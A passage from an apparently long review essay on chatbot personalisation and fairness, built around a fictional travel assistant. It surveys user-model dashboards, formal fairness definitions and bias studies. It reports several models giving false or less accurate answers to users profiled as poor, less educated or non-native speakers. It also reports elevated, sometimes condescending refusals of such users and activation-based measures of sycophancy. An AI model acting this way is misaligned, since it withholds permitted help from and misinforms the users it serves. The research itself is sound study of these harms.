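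The researchers also asked the chatbot about travel to Hawaii, and it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that no direct flights were available. Ruth's short list left flights out, but a false answer like this one would mislead even a user who asked about them. This example shows that a model's picture of the user can change the facts in an answer as well as the tone. However, it is a single case from an artificial intervention on an old model, so it does not show how often such errors occur in ordinary conversations.

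Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard beside the chat window. It showed the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a level of confidence. Users could set any of these values themselves and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used versions of the system to choose an outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise programme.

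After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The comparison involved eight men and eleven women, so the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, women would have to correct more errors than men before they got answers that suited them. The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, which is the attribute that matters in Ruth's case, so the study has no accuracy figure for it.

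The controls helped participants discover unequal treatment. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. People tended to trust the chatbot more when its assumptions about them were correct, but discovering stereotypes often reduced their trust.

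The same man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as female. Although the classification was wrong, the dashboard reported it accurately, which is what matters for explaining an answer. Showing his true gender instead would have hidden why he was getting those suggestions.

### Displays of the chatbot's own traits

Two later studies used a chatbot's activations to show users how it was disposed to behave, rather than to show its model of the user. These displays test whether people without technical training can make use of activations.

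In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. To measure a trait such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users when the facts or the users' interests call for correction), the researchers had a model answer questions under opposite instructions. They took the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases as the direction for that trait. They then scored each participant's instructions by how far the resulting activations pointed in that direction. About half of the participants saw their scores in a circular chart before chatting.

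Participants misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse, generally expecting more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores showed. They made these predictions before anyone saw the chart, so the study could not test whether the chart improved them. Afterwards, participants who had seen the chart were no more confident than those who had not that they could predict unintended behaviour, but they trusted the chatbot more (an average of 5.60 on a seven-point scale, against 5.13). This is worrying because a display that raises trust without improving judgement could make users less careful.

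The 2026 study by Karny and colleagues tested judgement directly, with 246 participants. One group saw no display, another saw a fixed chart, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message and marked sudden shifts. Participants rated six traits before and after a ten-minute chat. The researchers measured error as the typical distance between these ratings and the scores from the activations:

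error = √(⅙ Σ (rating − score)²).

Both activation displays modestly reduced the error, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the changing chart did better than the fixed one by a similar amount. The displays also made participants less overconfident in their predictions. However, the charts showed the same kind of scores that the researchers used to mark the ratings, so participants could improve partly by repeating what they had seen. In a stricter test, participants would predict what the chatbot would write in a new situation.

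A display of the user model that updates during the conversation might help Ruth more than a fixed profile. If the system lowered its estimate of her income just after she asked about help with debts, she could see which message caused the mistake.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

Some participants in Chen and colleagues' study felt uncomfortable when they saw that the chatbot had classified them. Monteiro and colleagues examined such reactions more closely using a tool that drew inferences about participants from their ChatGPT histories and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each participant chose six inferences to judge, and the tool added the ones it rated most sensitive. The inferences came from this tool, so they show what a system could conclude from the chats, not what ChatGPT had concluded.

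The 18 participants were more interested than upset, with average ratings of 4.33 and 1.67 on five-point scales. One compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, and in those cases they often objected less to the inference itself than to not understanding how the tool could have made it.

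Errors were one source of discomfort. One participant had pasted a job description into a chat, and the tool treated its details as facts about that participant. It also inferred a habit from another participant's single request. Participants wanted to correct such mistakes, but correction could not help with the 15 inferences they considered accurate but did not want exposed. They wanted limits on who could use these. Across all inferences, average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 for use by the chatbot's provider, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Some feared that advertisers would exploit health problems or other weaknesses.

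These users knew a good deal about AI, and people with less experience might be more alarmed. The participants also judged the inferences without seeing them affect an answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, where people could see a stereotype change the answers they got, one woman said it made her sad that she got better answers with her gender set to male. Ruth might be amused that a chatbot inferred she is poor, but less so after learning that she missed out on nine flights because of it.

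### Whether a correction changes what the system does

A correction works only if the display is connected to the mechanism that produces the answers. If a participant had deleted an inference from Monteiro and colleagues' tool, the deletion would not have affected ChatGPT's answers, because the tool was separate from ChatGPT.

The dashboard built by Chen and colleagues connects its controls most directly to the model's answers, because the controls alter the activations themselves. Tests with opposite settings show that this changes the answers. But the original conversation remains in the prompt, and the researchers assumed that the model represents each attribute independently. If Ruth set her socioeconomic status to high, the model might still treat her as a poorer customer because of what it had inferred about her education. A convincing test would check whether the answers she then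 received matched those given to someone the model had never classified as poor.

Corrections to stored text are easier to understand but can leave the same information elsewhere. According to OpenAI, deleting a saved memory does not remove the chat it came from, and deleting the chat may not remove the memory. Users who want to erase something completely also have to delete it from uploaded files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but leaves the source in place. A travel assistant with a similar option could stop mentioning Ruth's debts and still rank cheap flights first because of them. Even after a complete deletion, the system could infer her debts again the next time she asked about an overnight coach.

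Neither Dash and colleagues nor Zaman and Hoque tested whether correcting a memory changes later answers. Ruth could check with a counterfactual test, which repeats a request with one fact about the user changed. She would ask for the Lisbon flights, correct the note about the debts and ask again. A longer list would suggest that the correction had worked. If the list stayed short, either the correction had failed or something else had shortened it. She would need to repeat the test several times, because flights sell out and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

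Users can prevent some inferences instead of having to correct them. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about ways of quitting. In a test on about 36 questions, human reviewers found that almost all the rewritten versions revealed less about the user and that around nine in ten were still as useful. This protects privacy but limits personalisation, since a chatbot cannot adapt its advice to the person trying to quit if the question leaves out who that is.

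Seeing her profile helps Ruth because the assistant is wrong about her. A customer who really is short of money would find an accurate profile and have nothing to correct. Her only way to get the longer list might be to enter a false income. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study also pointed out that a poor person may be uncomfortable having to mark herself as poor. Her complaint would be about how the agency uses a true fact, and seeing the profile does not settle whether that use is fair.

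## What fairness means when people are meant to be treated differently

Suppose the assistant was right that Ruth is short of money. She could still object to seeing five flights when Colin saw fourteen. The agency could reply that a personalised assistant is supposed to show different people different things.

The principle "treat like cases alike" does not settle this dispute. Accounts of fairness that compare how a system treats different people all accept it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes, but they disagree about what it demands. *Fairness as Equal Concession* traces four common formal definitions of fairness to this principle. Ruth and Colin both want to reach Lisbon in the first week of May, but their incomes differ. Whether the agency treats them fairly depends on which of these facts should count.

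A difference between two people is relevant if it justifies treating them differently for the purpose at hand. If Ruth used a wheelchair, that would be relevant to the hotel rooms the assistant suggested, but not to the exchange rate it quoted. The purpose has to be the user's own task, in this case finding a flight. If the agency could make its own profit the purpose instead, any trait that predicts spending would become relevant, and almost no personalisation would count as unfair.

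### Why identical treatment is not enough

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that treating all groups identically is often a mistake. For example, if a clothing shop bans staff from wearing anything on their heads, US law lets it refuse an interviewee's baseball cap but generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. Much research on language models has nonetheless rewarded identical treatment, and 32 of the 37 fairness tests the paper reviewed took it as the ideal. A cautious agency might likewise tell the assistant to ignore every difference between customers.

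Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups and half for equal treatment. They scored models on two measures:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

On questions that call for a distinction, A is the number of correct answers and B + C is the number of wrong ones. On questions that call for equal treatment, D + E is the number of answers that single out a group. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on difference awareness, while one that always does scores 0.5 on contextual awareness, even if it picks the right group wherever there is one.

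OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 on two older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually reduced their difference awareness. After this instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it.

These were models from 2024, and newer work suggests that models already had part of this ability. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that models apply the easier rule of equal treatment instead of working out whether a group difference is relevant. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether a group difference mattered in the situation and then answer. This method recognised more of the justified differences than four alternatives in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. But giving a model the correct decision about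 relevance did not always improve its final answer.

High scores on these questions partly measure agreement with the people who wrote them. One question asks whether there should be an effort to raise the share of Black Americans among university and college teachers, and the answer marked correct is yes. Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may prefer other questions. A developer can have a model check for relevant differences, but somebody still has to decide which differences are relevant.

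### Individual fairness

The best-known attempt to make "treat like cases alike" precise began with a case close to Ruth's. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a tracking company estimated website visitors' income and shopping habits and sorted the visitors into 66 groups. The bank Capital One used the groups to decide which credit cards to show them. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, responded with a condition now known as individual fairness:

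D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them for the task. It runs from 0, for people alike in every way that matters, to 1, for people who are very different. The system M gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. If the distance between Ruth and Colin is 0.1 and Colin always gets the full list, Ruth must get it at least nine times out of ten.

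The condition limits differences in treatment, but it doesn't require that the treatment be good. An assistant that showed everybody the same five bad flights would satisfy it. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) uses counterexamples to argue that similar treatment is not enough to ensure fairness.

His more damaging objection is that choosing d already requires a moral judgement about fairness, because someone must decide which features make two people similar for a task and how much each feature matters. If the agency measures distance by ability to pay, Ruth and Colin are far apart and her short list is acceptable. If it measures distance by where and when they want to fly, the distance is zero and their lists must match. The formula works with either measure. Fleisher adds that a measure learned from human judgements may reproduce human bias, and that for many tasks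 the values involved cannot be weighed on a single scale. He concludes that individual fairness is one useful tool among several but cannot serve as the definition of fairness.

Dwork and colleagues concede much of this. They call justifying the measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and want the measure to be public and open to dispute. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organisation might propose it. The company's commercial interests are treated separately, as a loss that it may minimise only while meeting the fairness condition. This separation prevents the agency from declaring income relevant merely because sorting customers by income sells more tickets. Outside control matters more when a user model contains hundreds of facts, because a company can then find some difference between any two customers.

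*Preference-Informed Fairness* (Yona, 2019) points out that people who are alike in every relevant way may still want different things, so giving them similar outcomes can leave some with outcomes they like less. If Ruth hates flying at night and Colin doesn't mind it, showing them identical lists of flights would serve her worse. An alternative from the theory of fair division is envy-freeness, under which nobody should prefer another person's outcome to their own.

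### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare Ruth, in effect, with a different version of herself. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

A is the protected attribute, X is everything else the system observes about the person, U stands for hidden background factors, and Ŷ is the system's output. Checking the condition involves estimating U from the facts about the person, changing A from a to a′, and recalculating everything A influences, including the output. This requires a causal model, which specifies what influences what.

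Their example of a car insurer shows why leaving the attribute out isn't enough. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but do not drive more aggressively. If the insurer ignores race and charges more for red cars, it overcharges people of that race. In a simple linear model, the insurer can avoid this by including race, which lets it separate the part of the colour preference that reflects aggression from the part that reflects race.

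Similarly, the travel agency could delete the "income" field and still shorten Ruth's list because she asked about coaches. Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that a language model cannot be kept unaware of such attributes, because they appear throughout ordinary text and models readily infer them from it.

Counterfactual fairness can also forbid too much. Suppose low income is the protected attribute. If Ruth were richer, she might never have asked about coaches, so the assistant must not let that question affect her list. But she might not have written "keep it cheap" either, so the strict definition would wrongly treat following her own instruction as unfair. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow the attribute to affect the output along some causal paths. The agency could let income act through Ruth's request but not through her old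 questions. This is sensible, but to choose the paths, the agency must again decide which differences are relevant. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that the definition needs prior choices about which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours.

A counterfactual test is much simpler than this definition because it changes one fact in the prompt and keeps the rest of the person's history the same. A Ruth who had always been richer would probably also have different past trips and habits. The way a tester states the fact can also matter. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) distinguishes telling a model the user's gender from giving it the user's name, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of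 cue can change the conclusion. So a test that finds no effect for one cue is weak evidence about the others.

Scholars also dispute whether counterfactual fairness adds much to a simple comparison of groups. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies it also gives groups the same distribution of results, and that any algorithm that gives groups the same distribution needs only a trivial change to satisfy it. The title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) states the opposite view.

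### Equal results and equal errors

Demographic parity requires a system to give a result equally often in each group, so poorer and richer customers would be equally likely to get the full list. The agency could still wrong individuals, for instance by giving the full list to the poorer customers who had no use for it. Equality of opportunity applies only to people for whom the result is right. It requires poorer and richer customers who would use a full list to get it equally often.

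Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, apply similar ideas to systems that estimate probabilities. One of their examples is a woman who likes American football, and they ask whether an advertising platform is as likely to show her a football advertisement as it is to show one to an equally interested man. They consider three conditions:

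- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.7, about 70% have the property in question.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property receive the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the property receive the same average score in each group.

They prove that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the property is equally common in both groups. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that has the property, s₊ the average score of those who have it and s₋ the average score of those who lack it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

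p = p·s₊ + (1 − p)·s₋, and therefore p(1 − s₊) = (1 − p)s₋.

The balance conditions make s₊ and s₋ the same in both groups. Two different values of p can then satisfy the equation only if s₊ = 1 and s₋ = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Suppose the assistant estimates how likely each customer is to want only the cheapest flights, and 60% of poorer customers and 20% of richer ones do. In both groups, those who want only the cheapest flights score 0.8 on average and the others 0.3. The average score of poorer customers is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the true share. For richer customers it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4, twice the true share. If the agency corrected this error without changing the scores of poorer customers, it would have to break one of the balance conditions. A poorer customer who is willing to pay for a direct flight might then score higher than a richer customer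 with the same wishes, and so see fewer direct flights.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms, and it means critics can nearly always find a reasonable standard of fairness that a scoring system fails to meet.

These standards are hard to apply to a chatbot's open-ended answers. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) notes that statistical parity applies only where a system makes a classification. If Ruth asks for help planning a weekend, no single result is the favourable one, and there is no correct answer to calculate an error rate from. Anthis and colleagues add that a general-purpose model has no fixed population of users and no fixed list of irrelevant attributes. A lender may need to ignore gender, whereas someone editing an email about a dispute at work may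 need the model to understand how gender matters. A system that combines two fair components may still be unfair. Anthis and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses, and recommend evaluating particular uses instead. This is less discouraging for the travel agency than for the developer of its model, because the agency has one main task and can count flights.

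### Benefit to every group that supplies its data

Parity can suit decisions about hiring or prison sentences. In medicine, however, a doctor may need to treat men and women differently in order to treat both well. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, therefore start from the medical principles of doing the best one can and doing no harm. If a system uses a group attribute, they argue, its use should be in the interest of every group. Let R_g be the error rate for group g, h₀ a general model that ignores the attribute, and h_g the model or predictions meant for group g. They set two conditions:

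rationality: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀)

envy-freeness: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every other group g′.

Rationality means that personalisation leaves no group worse off than the general model would. Envy-freeness means that no group would do better with the predictions meant for another group.

Suppose the agency has equal numbers of younger and older customers and predicts which flights they will like. Without using age, its error rate is 20% for both groups. When it asks for age and uses it, the error rate becomes 12% for younger customers and 24% for older ones. The average falls to 18%, so the agency may well report an improvement even though older customers now get worse predictions, which violates rationality. Older customers would also get a lower error rate, 19%, if they claimed to be young, which violates envy-freeness. The agency could instead give everyone the predictions meant for younger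 customers, which would reduce the average error to 15.5% and remove the need to ask for anyone's age. This lower error would also show that the original general model was not the best available.

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) reports this pattern in real medical data. The researchers trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, and compared versions with and without age and sex as inputs.

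| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The table shows errors on the training data, but men under 30 and women over 60 also did worse on new data. Such losses often occur because a simple model makes one adjustment for age and another for sex, so it misses effects that occur only in a particular combination of the two. The standard method significantly raised at least one group's error rate in four of six clinical datasets. No method of personalisation avoided violations on every dataset, so the researchers advise developers to check each model.

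Suriyakumar and colleagues also note that if both conditions hold, people can expect the most accurate predictions when they report their group truthfully. If a poor customer has to enter a false income to get a better list of flights, the agency is violating envy-freeness.

This account suits much personalisation because users often do not compete with each other. Showing Ruth more flights takes nothing from Colin, whereas an employer who hires one applicant must turn another away. But the conditions protect groups on average and can fail individuals. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes the underlying idea as a choice that a majority of each group would make, which leaves open what happens to the minority.

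Language models can make this problem worse. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles raised average alignment accuracy in five of seven models, but only by making the responses within each group more alike. It therefore recommends judging personalisation by how well it preserves individual differences. The conditions also assume that people want accuracy, but a system can correctly predict that Ruth will click on a cheap flight without helping her find a good one.

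### To whom a system owes fairness

Much of the older research on fairness concerns people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants. Eloundou and colleagues call this third-person fairness and distinguish it from first-person fairness, which is fairness towards the user. People use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's, so studying only third-person decisions would miss much of what chatbots do.

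A chatbot can be unfair to both its user and the person the user is writing about in a single conversation. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, Lakisha uses a chatbot to write a reference for Emily, who is applying for a job at Harvard. The chatbot is unfair to Lakisha if it writes worse letters for users with names like hers, and unfair to Emily if it describes women as less brilliant than men. Either fault could harm Emily, even if she never uses the chatbot.

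Anthis and colleagues describe multi-sided fairness, which covers the producers of a system's content as well as its users and the people its output is about. When someone asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, fairness to the shops could mean equal exposure, or exposure in proportion to how well each shop suits the request. The second standard is better for users, but it allows whoever defines a good match to favour some producers. A different problem arises when someone asks a chatbot how to roast coffee beans. The chatbot may take its answer from several websites and send visitors to none of them, which treats the websites equally but gives them no exposure.

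For the travel agency, these claims can conflict. Showing each airline equally often would be fair to the airlines in one sense, but it would fill Ruth's list with flights that don't suit her. An airline's claim seems weaker than Ruth's, since she came for help with her trip, but the agency still should not drop an airline for reasons unrelated to what customers need.

### Dresses, restaurants, plain words and flights

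Suppose a man and a woman each ask a chatbot what to wear to a summer wedding, and it suggests a suit to him and a dress to her. If gender is a protected attribute, the advice fails counterfactual fairness because it would change with the user's gender. That standard is too strict here if most users want clothes that are conventional for their gender. The group-benefit conditions suit this case better, since they allow the advice if men and women each do better with it than with general advice or the other group's advice. A woman who prefers suits would still get a poor answer. The chatbot can avoid this by suggesting both outfits or asking what she prefers, and anything she has already said about her taste is better evidence than her gender.

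A surname is even weaker evidence of what a user wants. Eloundou and colleagues mention that a chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. They note that names do not reliably reveal demographic attributes, but that using them might still raise a user's expected satisfaction. If people with Korean surnames like Korean food slightly more than other people do, recommending a Korean restaurant might benefit the group on average, but it would treat the user's ancestry as if it were her taste.

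Race also differs from an arbitrary trait such as a preference for aisle seats. As *Relative notions of fairness* explains, race has limited people's access to jobs, education, credit and housing all at once, so another guess based on race adds to that pattern. Individual fairness gives a good answer here if similarity between users is measured by location, budget and past choices. For example, if a user has booked ten Korean meals, those bookings show what she likes, regardless of her surname.

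For systems that can hear the user's voice, *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) treats adapting to age or gender as appropriate only if the user explicitly asks for it. This rule would prevent the restaurant guess, but it works less well for someone who left school early and struggles with long sentences, because she may not know she can ask for shorter ones. Milano and colleagues raise a similar worry that user controls protect people unequally because some have more expertise than others.

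Whether it is fair for a chatbot to use simpler language with a less educated customer depends on what it simplifies. Short words may help her understand an airline's refund policy, but she could miss out on the refund if the answer leaves out the deadline for claims. Her education should affect only the wording, because she needs the same facts as any other customer. A good test is whether she can do everything with the simple answer that another customer could do with the original.

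Income is relevant to Ruth's flights in a similarly limited way. If she is poor, listing cheap flights first saves her time. Leaving out the expensive ones would stop her from choosing them, and she can skip them in a moment anyway. The agency might argue that long lists are tiring and that she could not afford those flights, but a direct flight with a higher fare might be cheaper overall if a long stopover would cost her a day's wages.

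Most of these accounts of fairness count against the short list, though each depends on a choice made beforehand. Individual fairness rules it out if customers are compared by the trip they want, and counterfactual fairness rules it out if income is a protected attribute. Requiring equal average list lengths would also rule it out, but the agency could comply by cutting Colin's list to five. Under the group-benefit conditions, the agency would have to show that poorer customers find better flights with the short list than with the full one.

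In the original example, Ruth is not poor. Even if short lists helped poor customers on average, the agency would be treating her differently because of a poverty she does not have. To be a reason for different treatment, a difference has to be true of the person as well as relevant to the task, and two old questions about coaches and debts are too little evidence of poverty to justify hiding nine flights.

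## Evidence of unequal treatment in answers, advertisements and prices

The travel agency is invented, but researchers have looked for the same kind of unequal treatment in real systems, mostly with counterfactual tests. For chatbots, the differences they found range from almost none to large, depending largely on which fact the researchers change and how they convey it to the model.

### Changing only the user's name

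OpenAI's study of its own models is the usual baseline. Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers to them with a different user name. They chose names typical of men or women and of four racial groups, and gave them to the model through memory or custom instructions. The data contained 1.1 million distinct messages, most of them sorted into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or recommending restaurants. The researchers tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, and used one of them, GPT-4o, to compare the answers.

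GPT-4o rated the quality of answers from only one of the six models, GPT-4o-mini, on nine criteria, including accuracy and completeness. The ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race.

The researchers then looked for harmful stereotypes. In one example, a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot suggests teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man, the pair of answers fits a stereotype. But chatbots vary their answers at random, so such a pair can also arise by chance. The study therefore used a net rate:

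net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it.

If men and women each got teaching projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would reverse it, so the net rate would be zero.

For gender, the net rate over random English conversations was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo when it wrote stories, but the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers also tested four models before reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found biases roughly 3 to 12 times larger than in the finished versions. They chose the 19 tasks for this comparison partly because they showed bias, and other late changes to the models may have contributed to the improvement.

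GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes agreed well with human raters' judgements (correlation 0.86). For race, the correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The low rates of racial stereotyping are therefore less certain.

A first name is a small part of what a chatbot can learn about someone. The test kept each user's message the same, so it could not detect worse treatment of people who write differently or ask about different things. It did not cover income, age or later turns of a conversation. OpenAI's standard text for custom instructions, which described the profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests", may also have reduced the effect. Names stored in memory produced stereotypes about twice as often as names in custom instructions, though both rates were low.

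### Changing what the system remembers

An AI system's memory of a user often contains much more than a name. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the emotional understanding of 15 language models after placing a user profile in each model's instructions. They wrote two versions of each of 30 profiles, one with wealth and useful connections and one with little money and few opportunities. One question asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly gets a promotion. The user's wealth has no bearing on Kevin's feelings, and the researchers removed nine of the 42 questions because human reviewers thought the right answer might vary with a person's background.

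Seven models scored significantly differently with the two versions. Six did better when the user was advantaged, by about one to five percentage points, and one did better when the user was disadvantaged. These are five of the seven:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
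| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

For some models, adding a user profile affected scores more than whose profile it was. Llama 3.2 lost about 20 percentage points with an advantaged user's profile and less than three more with a disadvantaged user's. Much of the harm may come from irrelevant information distracting the model, which affects every user whose information it remembers. The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users is a separate, smaller problem. With 33 questions remaining in the test, a gap of five percentage points amounts to fewer than two questions.

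The profiles were also much starker than most real memories, and a multiple-choice test about Kevin is weak evidence of the quality of a conversation. Fang and colleagues did find significant differences by age and gender when models chose advice for users with emotional problems. They also retrained two small models on 500 examples that rewarded ignoring irrelevant personal details. The advantage for privileged users fell from 1.7 points to 0.4 in one model, and from 5.5 points to a disadvantage of 2.3 in the other. Both models became somewhat worse at following instructions, so the method needs more work before developers can rely on it.

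*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used real conversations instead of invented profiles, drawing on 8,011 chats between language models and 1,396 people who had stated their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. Before each test question, the researchers inserted one of these chats, as if the same person were now asking about a symptom, a legal problem or a starting salary. They wrote the questions so that the right answer would not depend on who was asking.

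Llama 3 and Qwen3, the two models tested, often changed their answers depending on the user. In some subjects, more than half of the questions showed a significant difference between Black and white users or between women and men. On average, the differences were smaller and did not always disadvantage the groups one might expect. Both models suggested lower salaries to most non-white users than to white ones, but Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men. The largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year. Older users were less likely than younger ones to be told to see a doctor about the same symptoms, which could matter much more than the salary gaps.

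The share of affected questions probably overstates how often ordinary answers change. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues selected the questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence can most easily change the answer. The models also had to reply with only yes, no or a number. A chatbot that gives the reasons for and against seeing a doctor might treat users more equally than its one-word answers suggest, or its tone might differ between users in ways that are harder to notice.

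### Education, fluency and dialect

The most troubling results concern people who may depend on a chatbot because they have fewer other sources of help. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, 2024) put a short user biography before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave significantly fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native English speakers than they did without a biography. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers generally fared worst.

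Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it told a user that the question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for others. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse these users more often.

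The biographies caricatured the users, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. The models are also more than two years old. Still, every user asked exactly the same questions, so a drop in accuracy had to come from the biography.

A larger and more recent experiment gives up this control to study how people write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests in Chinese for writing help and had a language model translate them into English at different levels of skill. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Another model rated the answers on a five-point scale, using a good translation as the reference for what the user meant.

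More fluent requests generally got better answers. A one-point improvement on a four-point scale in one aspect of the request, such as vocabulary or spelling, was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. Using a model ten times larger improved answers by about 0.21 points. The models rarely copied users' spelling or grammar mistakes, but they tended to reproduce weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with a job application because her English is poor may therefore get a weaker letter than a fluent speaker would.

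This does not show that the models recognised non-native speakers and treated them worse. The lowest level for content called for vague or off-topic ideas, and any assistant would struggle with a vague request. Human reviewers gave the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some information was lost. The automated ratings also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.55). But whatever the cause, a user is worse off if a chatbot could have asked what she meant and instead wrote a poor answer.

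A model's accuracy can also depend on the dialect of the question. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compared questions in standard American English with versions in other varieties of English. On a broad test of knowledge, accuracy on questions that a model had answered correctly in the standard version fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when they were in Singaporean or African American English. This selection exaggerates the drop, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Average accuracy over all the questions also fell, but by less.

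### Why the results differ

Two studies compared several ways of conveying the same identity, and their results explain much of the disagreement. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* tested seven models on advice, medical claims, moral judgements and political writing, and collected more than ten million answers. It tested whether the models treated groups differently in 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference in only one combination. Real conversation histories produced differences in nine, and a statement such as "I am a woman" in the user's message produced them in 20.

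OpenAI's study used a cue much like the weakest of these, so its low rates are compatible with the larger effects in other studies. A model may treat an explicit statement as a request for a tailored answer. But people rarely state their race before asking a health question, so tests that use such statements can exaggerate the inequality in ordinary use. Conversation histories are more realistic, and their effects fell in between.

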